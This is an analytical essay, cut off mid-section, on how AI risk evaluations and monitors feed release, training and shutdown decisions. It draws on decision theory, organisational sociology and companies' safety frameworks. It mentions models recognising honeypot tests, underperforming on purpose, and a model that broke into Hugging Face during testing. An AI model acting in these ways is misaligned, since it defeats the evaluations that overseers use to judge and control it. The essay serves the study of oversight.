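# AI risk evaluations and monitors without power over release or shutdown decisions

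## What it takes for a measurement to affect a decision

An AI risk evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something that could cause serious harm. Companies that develop large AI models test their own products, and government institutes and independent research groups also run evaluations. Monitors check a system while people are using it and raise an alert when something looks wrong. Running these tools is a separate job from deciding whether to hold back a release or shut a system down, and the results may never reach the people who make those decisions.

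Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, that highly consequential release decisions by companies and governments "partially rely" on evaluations. That wording is fair, but it could describe a decision that a test result settled or one that executives made on other grounds while the result sat in an appendix.

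### The tools and the decisions

An *evaluation* is a test, usually run before or during release, of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In a capability evaluation, the evaluator gives the system a batch of tasks, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and counts the successes. Behaviour tests examine what the system tends to do. In one kind, called a honeypot, evaluators give the system a chance to cause harm when it appears to be unobserved, and record whether it does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that bad behaviour in a honeypot demonstrates a problem, but good behaviour is weak evidence of safety because a sophisticated system may recognise the test.

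A *monitor* is a tool that checks a system while it runs and raises an alert when it detects signs of trouble, for instance in users' requests or in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Forecasts concern models that nobody has trained yet, and they usually rely on looking for precursors, which are weaker skills that developers expect to appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this order isn't guaranteed, and that if the precursor and the dangerous skill appear together, there is no warning period.

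These tools could inform at least five decisions: whether to start or continue training a model, let the company's own staff use it, release it, restrict it, or shut it down. *Decision authority* is the recognised power to make one of them. Much testing has clustered around release, but METR, which tests models for developers, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that models pose risks earlier. Employees can misuse a model before its release, an autonomous system can misbehave during training, and thieves can steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as soon as they exist. METR also notes that withdrawing a model from the public or stopping its internal use ends the risk from that use, whereas stopping a training run leaves the weights there to steal.

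Even a good test comes too late to affect decisions about training and internal use if it is scheduled for the week before launch. Outsiders also know far less about how companies make those earlier decisions than about release decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies have become more open about external releases, but that the rules for internal releases remain obscure, even though the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

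### The five parts of a decision link

A diagram in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) shows a common view of the path from risk to decision. A risk assessment yields requirements, which evaluators test in a controlled setting to produce signals such as failure rates. These signals then feed into governance decisions to deploy or block the system, give it more or less autonomy, escalate to human review, or roll back a change. This last step is the weak point because it doesn't specify who receives the signals or what that person must do about them. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, calls this the "evidence-to-decision gap". A complete set of test results does not settle whether to deploy, how long the conclusion holds, or what to do when someone changes a component.

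A *decision link* closes the gap. It consists of the rules and channels by which a result reaches someone with decision authority and obliges a response. It has five parts:

1. A named recipient, who has a duty to read the result.
2. A threshold: a result, chosen in advance, at which a stated response is due.
3. A person or body with decision authority.
4. A deadline for the decision.
5. A default action, which is what happens if nobody decides before the deadline, together with a rule for overrides, meaning decisions to go against what the result or the rule calls for.

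Most of these appear in recent proposals, though seldom together. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes "decision linkage" in a draft reporting checklist, which would have evaluators state which concrete decisions a result informs and which outcomes would trigger which action. Srivastava's scheme goes further by requiring every permission to operate to have a named authoriser, a date and an expiry. An expired permission counts as no permission, so the default is "off". Exceptions need a rationale, an approver and their own expiry. The scheme comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, who says nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

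Decision authority is the easiest part for organisations to fake. An organisation chart can show a human reviewer as a safeguard even if that reviewer cannot block or reverse the system's action. In that case, Srivastava marks the claim of human oversight as refuted, however diligent the reviewer is.

The threshold has to be set before the test, partly because it determines how many trials the test needs. If a system shows no failures in *n* independent trials drawn from its normal use, its true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 clean trials, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. A developer who will tolerate one failure in a hundred uses therefore doesn't have enough evidence to clear the system after 29 clean trials. Under Srivastava's rules, the claim that the system meets the threshold is then "unresolved",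 and an unresolved claim rules out full deployment where the possible harm is severe. Testing routinely produces inconclusive results like this, which is why the default action matters so much.

Thresholds can trigger two main types of response, and Ziosi and colleagues find both in frontier safety frameworks. These are the published policies in which developers say which risks they test for and what they will do at given thresholds. Some thresholds are tripwires, with responses such as "do not release", while others form a series of levels that each require a specific set of safeguards.

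### Grades of linkage

Links differ in how tightly they bind the decision. The examples in this table are invented.

| Grade | Effect on the decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | None | A score stays in the research team's folder. |
| For information | Someone with authority sees the result and owes no response | Executives get a monthly summary of monitor alerts. |
| Must be considered | No valid decision until the authority has looked at the result | The release committee cannot vote until its minutes record that it read the test report. |
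| Recommendation, refusable only with written reasons | The authority may go against the result, on the record | The safety lead advises delay; the committee launches anyway and files its reasons. |
| Veto | The holder can stop the activity, as opposed to advising against it | The head of security refuses the launch, and only the board can reverse her. |
| Automatic stop | Crossing the threshold halts the activity without a fresh decision | At the third alert, software cuts an AI agent's network access until a person restores it. |

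A veto lets an activity continue until somebody steps in, while an automatic stop halts it until somebody restarts it. This makes a large difference at night, when the person holding the veto may be asleep, or when using the veto would mean cancelling a colleague's product launch.

*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and by data scientists at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argues that each evaluation should have a clear role in decisions but that not every evaluation needs to decide a launch. A test of one debugging task can help developers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent. Whether the weakness should block release depends on how often users run into it and how badly it hurts them. Other tests are guardrails, and a rare but damaging failure on one of these may be enough to stop a launch even when average quality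 has improved.

The same paper argues that evidence needs to be validated against its intended use. A tool for screening ideas only has to separate the promising from the hopeless, while a tool that supports launch decisions has to estimate the size of benefits and harms reliably. The grade should therefore match the quality of the tool. A noisy monitor may be useful for information but harmful as an automatic stop, since every *false alarm*, an alert raised when the feared problem is absent, would interrupt the service. A low grade is fine if somebody chose it for a reason, but not if the test has it because nobody ever asked what the test was for.

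### Link failures and three other failures

A missing link between measurement and decision is only one of four possible explanations for harm after a release, and each calls for a different remedy.

One is a *coverage gap*, where no tool was set up to detect the thing that went wrong. Evaluators can only test for threats they have thought of, and uses change after release. Chou and colleagues give the example of a two-week experiment that tests a coding agent on routine debugging, after which users adopt the agent for moving whole codebases to new systems. Statistical reweighting can correct for tasks that were rare in the experiment but not for tasks that were absent, no matter how much data the experimenters collected.

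A tool can also cover the right hazard but measure it inaccurately. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, on which the model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. Another team changed the supporting software around the same model, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. If a developer had set a threshold at 50%, it would have cleared the model on the first result and stopped it on the second. Even a flawless link between the measurement and the decision would not have corrected the first figure.

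A risk is accepted when someone with decision authority has an accurate result, understands it, and chooses to go ahead. Whether that choice is wise or reckless, the measurement could have affected it. From outside, an accepted risk and an ignored result can be hard to tell apart, and a company has a strong incentive to describe an ignored result as an accepted risk. A record made before the decision can distinguish them if it shows the result and the reason for proceeding. Srivastava keeps the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision as three separate records for this purpose, so that none can be substituted for another unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so outside checks do not currently make up for a missing record.

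The remaining type is the *link failure* proper. A monitoring tool was in place and its reading was correct, or would have been, but no working arrangement delivered that reading to someone with authority in time and required a response. More or better tests will not fix this. Real events can combine several of these failures, as when a laboratory overlooks a result that was also inaccurate.

### A test that finishes the day after launch

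Suppose a laboratory launches a model on Tuesday and finishes its hazard test on Wednesday. The test has 40 tasks in which the model might give a novice dangerous technical help, and the model gives such help on 13 of them. Even if the test covers the right hazard and the count is accurate, this is a link failure, because nobody knew the figure on Tuesday and so nobody accepted the risk.

Suppose the laboratory now has a complete link between the measurement and the decision. Results go to a named person, the head of testing, who must pass them to a release committee of three. If the model completes 8 or more of the 40 tasks, it may be released only to vetted customers. The committee must decide by noon on Monday. Otherwise the launch is postponed, and only the chief executive can override the postponement, in writing and for at most 30 days. On Monday there is no result, so the launch is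 postponed. On Wednesday the result comes in at 13 tasks, and the committee approves a release to vetted customers only. The link has delayed the launch by a few days and lost the laboratory some sales.

If only the named recipient is missing and the other four parts are in place, the launch is still on hold on Monday. But Wednesday's result goes into a shared folder that nobody has a duty to open, and the committee still believes the test is running. Two weeks later the chief executive loses patience and signs an override, thinking the test is unfinished.

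If the threshold is missing instead, the committee gets the score on Wednesday and must decide then what it means. One member recalls that the previous model scored 11, so 13 seems like little change. Another has already booked the launch event. They may still restrict the release, but no rule requires it, and they would be choosing a threshold already knowing whether it would restrict this model.

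Without the committee, the head of testing has a result well over the threshold and nobody to report it to. The rules call for a restricted release, but no one has the power to order one. The product team had instructions to wait for the test, and it launches once the test is done.

Without a deadline, the default action never takes effect, because it depends on the deadline passing. The launch date is then the only date anyone is working to, and, as in the original story, the model is released on Tuesday and the result arrives on Wednesday. The committee then faces the harder question of whether to withdraw a product that people are already using. If the laboratory has published the weights for anyone to download, it can no longer withdraw the model.

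Finally, without a default action, launch preparations continue if the committee has no result by Monday noon, because nobody has told the engineers to stop. If there is a default but no rule for overrides, any sufficiently senior person can approve the launch in a chat message, without giving reasons or setting an expiry date. A year later, nobody can establish whether the laboratory accepted the risk or overlooked it.

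A faster test would have prevented the laboratory's failure only in the versions where the deadline or the default was missing. In the others, the laboratory has the result, in hand or filed away, and still goes wrong. Even when the link between the test and the decision is complete, it applies only to release. If staff had already been using the model for two months before that Tuesday, the test came two months too late for the decision on internal use.

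### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A hypothetical example of a laboratory can show how a link between a measurement and a decision might fail. Finding out whether such links work in practice takes empirical evidence, and the available kinds of evidence bear on different questions.

Decision theory can show when acting on a signal is better than ignoring it, but someone has to supply the assumed losses and error rates. Written rules show who is supposed to decide, which may not be who actually does. Bengio and colleagues warn that how much developers' safety frameworks matter in practice depends on how far developers carry them out, which outsiders can rarely check. Developers' own reports on their releases and incidents sometimes give enough dates to show whether a result came before or after a decision, but developers choose what to include and have a lot to lose.

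Official inquiries into disasters often have access to documents and witnesses that outsiders can't reach, so they can reconstruct who received a warning, when, and what that person did next. They are good evidence of how a warning affects a decision but poor evidence of how often it does, because warnings that worked seldom lead to an inquiry. Institutional records, such as a regulator's log of every case that met the threshold for action, show how often action followed, but on their own they don't show what would have happened without the rule.

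The best evidence on whether a measurement affects a decision comes from a randomised trial, in which chance determines who gets a measurement with an action attached and who does not. Such a trial can show that attaching the action changed the outcome. But a rule that works for hospital patients may not work for a company deciding whether to launch a product. Chou and colleagues argue that applying findings from one setting to another is legitimate only if people openly state and examine the assumptions involved. Those assumptions are demanding for AI, because the same organisation may run the test, set the threshold and profit from the launch.

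## When acting on a warning is worth it, and why organisations ignore warnings

Acting on a test result has drawbacks, so even a company that cared only about minimising harm would ignore some warnings, and decision theory shows which ones. Sociologists and political scientists have tried to explain why organisations also ignore warnings they should have heeded.

### What a test is worth

In *Information and Economic Behavior*, Arrow (1973) treats the fact that firms, consumers and governments act as the most salient fact about them. If action is what matters, the value of a piece of information is how much it improves the choice someone makes with it.

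A test's *value of information* is the expected loss of the decision-maker's best option without the test, minus her expected loss if she sees the result before choosing. An option's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. To get her expected loss with the test, we calculate the expected loss of her best option for each possible result, then average these figures, weighted by how likely each result is.

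If the same option is best whatever the result, the two numbers are equal and the test's value for that decision is zero, even if it is accurate, expensive and interesting to the research team. An evaluation has no value for the decision to launch if it finishes after launch day, or if even its worst possible score would not change the launch date.

A free test can't have negative value for someone who understands it and may ignore the result, because she can always do what she would have done without it. This no longer holds if a rule requires her to follow the result, as an automatic stop does.

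### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a company can either release a model now or delay it and fix any flaw. Write *p* for the probability that the model has a serious flaw, *L* for the loss from releasing a flawed model, and *C* for the cost of delay. Releasing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, while delaying costs *C* for certain. Delay is cheaper when *C* < *p* × *L*, or, dividing both sides by *L*, when

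*p* > *C* / *L*.

Under the *cost-loss rule*, a company should act on a warning when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting avoids. If delaying a release costs 10 and avoids a loss of 100 when there is a flaw, the company should delay whenever the chance of a flaw is above 10%. If engineers can repair only half of all flaws during the delay, the average loss avoided when there is a flaw falls to 50, and the threshold rises to 20%. If they can't repair any, the delay isn't worth it, however likely a flaw is.

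Being right most of the time is therefore a poor defence for ignoring warnings. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), a study of why governments fail to anticipate attacks, repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year colleagues came to him predicting war, and every year he denied it. He said he was wrong only twice, which is an excellent record counted by years, but he was wrong about the two world wars.

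### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model causes a loss of 100, while a delay causes a loss of 10 but prevents the larger one. Without a test, the company should release the model, because 5% is below the 10% threshold. Its expected loss is then 5. Now suppose the company has a test that catches 80% of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have the flaw and 950 don't.

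| Policy | Sound models delayed | Flawed models delayed | Flawed models released | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the test and release everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Delay everything | 950 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Obey the test (10% false-alarm rate) | 95 | 40 | 10 | 2.35 |
| Obey the test (50% false-alarm rate) | 475 | 40 | 10 | 6.15 |

With the better test, 135 of 1,000 models set off an alarm. Delaying them costs 1,350, and the ten flawed models the test misses cost another 1,000, for an average of 2.35 per model. The chance of a flaw is about 30% (40 in 135) after an alarm, well above the threshold, and 1.2% (10 in 865) after a clean result. Because the result changes the choice, the test is worth 2.65 per model.

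With a 50% false-alarm rate, 515 models set off an alarm and only 40 of them have the flaw. That 8% chance of a flaw is below the threshold, so a company that understood the test would release the model anyway. If the company ignores the test, the expected loss is still 5. A rule that forced it to obey such a poor test would raise the expected loss to 6.15.

In this example, obeying alarms is worthwhile until the false-alarm rate reaches about 38%. This rate is the share of *sound models* that set off an alarm, which is easily confused with the share of *alarms* that are false. Even with the better test, 95 of the 135 alarms (70%) are false, and the company should still obey them. It should keep doing so until nine in ten alarms are false.

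People who live through the delays may find this hard to accept. The 40 models that the company repairs never hurt anybody, so from outside all 135 delays can look unnecessary. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim on the same problem in war: if an attacker cancels his plans because he has lost the advantage of surprise, the prediction of an attack turns out false and the analysts lose credit for it.

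Higher stakes can make the better test worthless too. If a flawed release costs 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for delay falls to 1%, and the company should delay the model even without a test. A clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to 1.2%, so the company should delay whatever the test shows. If the test caught 90% of flaws, a clean result would lower the chance to 0.6%, and the company could release the model.

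Nobody knows the equivalent of the 80% figure for AI models. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations set only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a failure may reflect the evaluators' technique or a model that underperforms on purpose. Their *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists assumptions that must hold before a clean result means much: the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, a model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous ones, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. The paper proposes that regulation halt development if the results are bad or if developers can't justify these assumptions.

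In cost-loss terms, the proposal makes delay the default until a developer shows that its tests miss very little. In the example, that default is right if a flawed release causes a loss of 1,000, but wrong if the loss is 100. Much of the disagreement over the proposal is therefore probably about the size of the possible loss, which no evaluation of the model measures.

### When the loss falls on other people

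The example counts everyone's losses. A company loses sales when it delays a release, but other people may suffer most of the harm from a flawed model. Suppose the company bears 20 of the 100. Its threshold is then 10/20, or 50%, so an alarm that means a 30% chance of a flaw is too weak to justify a delay for the company. Acting on the better test cuts the total loss per model from 5 to 2.35, but it raises the company's share from 1 to 1.55.

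Such a company understands the warning but ignores it. A clearer report wouldn't change its decision, though legal liability or a regulator with a veto might. The organisational theories deal with a more puzzling case, in which an organisation ignores a warning even though acting on it would have served its own interests.

### Information as a sign of good management

In 1981 Martha Feldman and James March argued that organisations have reasons for gathering far more information than they can use in making decisions. *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, explains their argument. Feldman and March observed that people in organisations "ask for reports and do not read them", and sometimes act before the information arrives. If managers gathered information to make decisions, they would collect it before deciding and use what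 they had before asking for more.

Their main premise is that others judge managers by whether they seem to decide rationally, and that having a lot of information makes a decision look more credible. Managers also know that critics will review their choices later, so they collect information on as many outcomes as they can. The people who gather information are usually not the people who use it, and the gatherers have their own incentives to collect a lot.

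For an AI company, this predicts that testing will grow with the number of people watching. The company would add evaluations when journalists and legislators take an interest, commission new ones while earlier results are still unread, and publish long reports that did not affect the launch. Evidence against the theory would include a company dropping tests once it saw that no result could alter a decision, or delaying a launch to wait for a late result. Because symbolic testing needs an audience, stronger evidence would be a company paying for tests nobody outside would hear about and then acting on the results.

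An unread monitoring log is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because Feldman and March also describe organisations collecting information for surveillance, and this information matters only when something needs correcting. A monitor can have a high value of information even if a thousand readings in a row change nothing, provided somebody acts on the next one if it is bad.

They also explain why people disbelieve good information. When rival groups use information to win arguments, decision-makers learn to discount it, including the parts that are true. If executives at an AI company think the safety team exaggerates, they may treat a test with a 10% false-alarm rate as though the rate were 50%, and ignore alarms they should act on. If mistrust of motives is the explanation, executives should believe the same finding more readily when it comes from testers they regard as neutral.

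### Procedures detached from practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977) make a similar argument about departments and rules in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Society expects a proper organisation to have certain features, and one that lacks them looks negligent to courts, insurers and its own staff. Organisations therefore adopt these features whether or not they improve the work. A building needs No Smoking signs even if nobody enforces them. Econometric analyses help to justify a company's plans even if no one reads them, and if a plan fails, managers can use the analyses to show they were prudent.

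These outside rules are general, so following them closely would often get in the way of particular daily tasks. Organisations usually solve this by *decoupling*, which means keeping the formal structure while staff settle the real work informally. They also avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between the structure and the work. Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mostly where outsiders can't easily judge the output, as with schools. They expect structure and work to stay closely aligned where customers can check the product.

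An AI company fits both descriptions. Customers soon find out whether a coding model writes good code, but they can't easily tell whether it could cause a rare catastrophe. The theory therefore predicts that the same company will base its release decisions closely on quality scores and only loosely on risk scores. It also predicts that companies across the industry will publish similar safety frameworks but follow different practices, and that they will resist inspectors who want to see how executives decided on a launch.

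The theory would be in doubt if companies invited such inspectors in, or if what a company wrote in its framework reliably predicted what it did. One costly delay wouldn't disprove the theory, because a company might delay once for appearances. Several delays that no outsider knew about at the time would be stronger evidence against it.

Decoupling need not be dishonest. Meyer and Rowan stress that staff often act in good faith and work hard informally to solve problems, so a company with an empty formal procedure might still respond to a bad result because two engineers discussed it over lunch. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where firms responded locally, without firm-wide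 coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A company that is faking may need penalties, while one that is muddling through may only need a named recipient for warnings and a deadline for responding.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a gap between means and ends has become more common, and more consequential, than the gap between policy and practice. Their premise is that growing demands for accountability press organisations to do what their policies promise. When it is unclear how an activity relates to its goal, an organisation can carry out its policy in full and still miss the goal. As it tries to monitor such activities, its internal structure grows more complex, and it keeps reforming itself and diverts resources from its core goals.

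At an AI company this would look like diligence, because staff would run every promised test on time and the release committee would respect every threshold. But the scores would have little to do with the harm the models later cause. The company would rewrite its framework every year, and people who could be strengthening safeguards would write test reports instead. It would be good evidence against this if the scores predicted later incidents, or if the revisions removed tests that had proved useless. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for a similar check on corporate social responsibility, with researchers shifting from whether companies implement their programmes to how those programmes affect the environment and society.

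Binding the release decision to a test keeps a company from ignoring warnings, but it can make things worse if the test predicts harm poorly. In the worked example, binding the decision to a good test that the company had been ignoring cuts the expected loss from 5 to 2.35, while binding it to a poor test raises the loss from 5 to 6.15. Reformers who know only that a company released a model despite an alarm can't tell whether binding the decision to the test would reduce the expected loss or increase it.

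### Warnings that leaders hear and dismiss

Betts writes about warnings that are accurate and reach top leaders but change nothing. He attributes the major failures mainly to leaders' psychology rather than to analysts missing the relevant data, and concludes that reorganising the flow of information can't prevent these failures.

Betts assumes that the evidence is ambiguous, that leaders are short of time, and that analysis and decisions influence each other instead of happening in sequence. He was briefly a junior staff member of the National Security Council, which advises the US president, and recalls that even he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work. When experts disagree, leaders without their expertise have difficulty choosing between them.

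The October War of 1973, in which Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, shows how one alarm can affect the next. Israel's command had thought an attack more likely in May than it did in October, but none came in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right but couldn't persuade his colleagues. Betts learned this from a personal communication with the scholar Michael Handel, so it is thin evidence for a general rule. The worked example can still show what such a rule would imply. If each false alarm adds a loss of 5 in trust, the loss from obeying the better test rises from 2.35 to about 2.8, and obeying stops being worthwhile at a false-alarm rate of 25% instead of 38%.

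Betts also uses the 1973 war to argue against reorganisation. After the war, reformers in Israel proposed changes such as a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a stronger research department in the foreign ministry. The United States already had similar arrangements, and its intelligence services had also failed in 1973. Opposite habits can both lead to failure. The October 1973 failure happened largely because people disregarded warning signs that contradicted finished assessments. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, decision-makers' preference for the latest raw data over refined analysis contributed to the failure.

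The argument predicts that a bad result at an AI company will reach the chief executive, who will understand it and launch anyway. It also predicts that a safety lead who once called for a needless delay will have less influence the next time, and that new reporting lines will make little difference. These predictions would be wrong if most neglected results never reached anyone with the authority to decide, a question also raised by the radiation forecasts at Fukushima. They would also be wrong if companies that assigned each result a recipient, a deadline and a default action then began acting on the kinds of results they had previously ignored.

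A CIA review of Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, contrasts people who believe the right reforms could make intelligence nearly perfect with people who doubt that any reform can prevent failures. An AI company can aim to fail less often without taking either side. It can also run the same test on every model, with a fixed threshold and delay as the default, which is difficult for a government expecting an attack. A chief executive who wants to dismiss the result must then sign an override instead of just doing nothing, though Betts gives good reason to think that some would sign.

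### Evaluations as publicity

Another explanation is that alarming results can be good marketing for the developer, as Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from when OpenAI's model o1 was new. A finding that a model can scheme or hack also suggests that it is very capable. The developer controls evaluators' access to the model and chooses which results to feature in the accompanying report. A dangerous behaviour that appears in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that appears in 50%, so evaluators have an incentive to look for dramatic results over informative ones.

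Leicht is more worried that each time a company publishes an alarming result and releases the model anyway, people get more used to not reacting. If no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can point to the earlier warning and accuse the evaluators of crying wolf. The accusation is hard to rebut because evaluators rarely say whether the company should release the model. More testing could then make things worse as long as the results have no consequences.

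One reply is that evaluations can inform decisions other than the launch. Barnett and Thiergart don't think evaluations can guarantee safety, but they credit them with improving the science of testing, warning society about effects on jobs and possible misuse, and giving governments shared reference points for debates about regulation. Alarming results can build support for new requirements, and voluntary testing develops methods that later rules would need. The value-of-information calculation supports this reply, because a result that can't change the company's decision still has value for a customer or legislator if it could change theirs.

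The reply holds only where the result could change an outsider's decision. Selective publication weakens it further, because outsiders who see only the results a company chose to feature can't estimate how often its tests miss flaws or raise false alarms. Leicht proposes that evaluations lead to a recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to a release without limits, and to a statement of whether the finding concerns the present model or a trend. A neutral body could issue the recommendation instead of the evaluators. Anyone could then check later whether a warning had been a false alarm.

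Dull and embarrassing results, such as a safeguard that fails against a simple trick, are the hardest to explain as publicity. A company that published these as prominently as its models' dangerous capabilities would be hard to accuse of advertising.

### How often these mechanisms operate

None of these arguments shows how often its mechanism operates. Betts draws on surprise attacks from Pearl Harbor to the October War, all of which are famous because they succeeded. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, points out that successful warnings may go unnoticed even within the government, since analysts can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. Meyer and Rowan offer their claims as hypotheses and suggest tests, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

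Researchers can measure decoupling, at least in other fields. *Decoupling Among CSR Policies, Programs, and Impacts* used a rating agency's data on about 1,000 large companies to analyse how often their social and environmental policies, programmes and impacts diverged. An equivalent study of AI developers would need a list of releases and, for each one, the evaluation results available at the time, any threshold that applied and what the company did.

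Even then, the explanations would be hard to separate. If nobody read a test report before a launch, that would fit Feldman and March's explanation, Meyer and Rowan's, and the simpler one that people had too much to read. Finding out whether the report went unread because no decision depended on it would take a randomised trial, like those some hospitals have run on clinical alerts.

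## Who decides under AI companies' own safety rules

Most large AI developers have written down who is supposed to act on a test result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published frontier safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of the earliest frameworks and found that each set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards fell short. All three companies also said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, but this committed them to very little.

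The table lists the decision roles in the 2025 versions of six frameworks. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, and OpenAI has said it will revise its own.

| Company and version | Who advises and who decides | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides; the board can reverse the decision | High: no deployment until safeguards are sufficient. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards |
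| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff report on capabilities and safeguards; the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff write a safety case; an internal governance body decides whether it is adequate | No general release until that body accepts the safety case |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff submit a recommendation to deploy; executive officers or their delegates decide | High or critical: further review and safeguards, and a pause if Microsoft can't reduce the risk enough |
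| Meta, February 2025 | Research, product and specialist staff review the remaining risk; a leadership team decides | High: no release. Critical: development stops |
| xAI, August 2025 | Designated "risk owners" are responsible for reducing particular risks | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted queries |

All six companies keep the final decision in-house. Anthropic's 2025 rules stand out because they gave part of that decision to an officer whose job was the safety policy. xAI has the most precise threshold, a number that anyone with the test could check. The others mostly describe a level of danger and leave staff to judge whether a model has reached it. Google DeepMind puts the most steps between the test and the decision. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes early-warning evaluations, then an assessment of the risk before and after safeguards, then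 risk acceptance, with safety cases at what the company calls Critical Capability Levels.

### OpenAI's advisers, executives and board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

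OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment on all the evidence, so the test scores alone don't determine its decision. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how OpenAI would prevent the harm and how well each measure works. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or recommends changes.

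Every recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group's participation, since the group cannot "filibuster".

That clause sensibly prevents the committee from blocking a launch by never finishing its review, which would be a veto that nobody had meant to give it. But it also removes a useful default, under which no recommendation would mean no launch. On the scale of linkage from "unused" to "automatic stop", the group's advice falls below "must be considered", because a decision taken without the group is still valid. This makes it weaker than a recommendation that executives can refuse only with written reasons, which it resembles at first.

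The group is also not independent of the people it advises. Leadership appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms, and the chair decides when the group needs a final answer on a question. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had consolidated "all governance" of safety under this group and that rotation balances continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation may do that, but it also means that a member who wants another term depends on the executives whose launches the group reviews.

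The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and, according to OpenAI (2025), oversees major model releases. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is the only override in the framework that the chief executive doesn't control. But OpenAI doesn't have to wait for the committee before launching a model, so the board may be reviewing one that customers already have.

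The framework's firmest rules apply at its High and Critical thresholds. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Both rules depend on a judgment, so neither is automatic. The advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive can disagree. As worded, the second rule also lets OpenAI end the halt by specifying the safeguards, although the framework separately requires them to be in place during development.

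OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which is meant to satisfy California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI may not deploy the model without further safeguards. The company must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop holding, which is a better record than the older framework requires. However, the new framework refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for who makes the deployment decision.

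In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as yet to come. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September.

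For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, though some Astra training continued where it met new security requirements. This is roughly what the halt rule requires. But OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which one of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, so it is hard to say how much of the pause the threshold caused.

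### Safety cases as a condition for training

A model like Astra could do damage while it is still in training, so rules built around release come too late. On 28 September OpenAI proposed a check during training.

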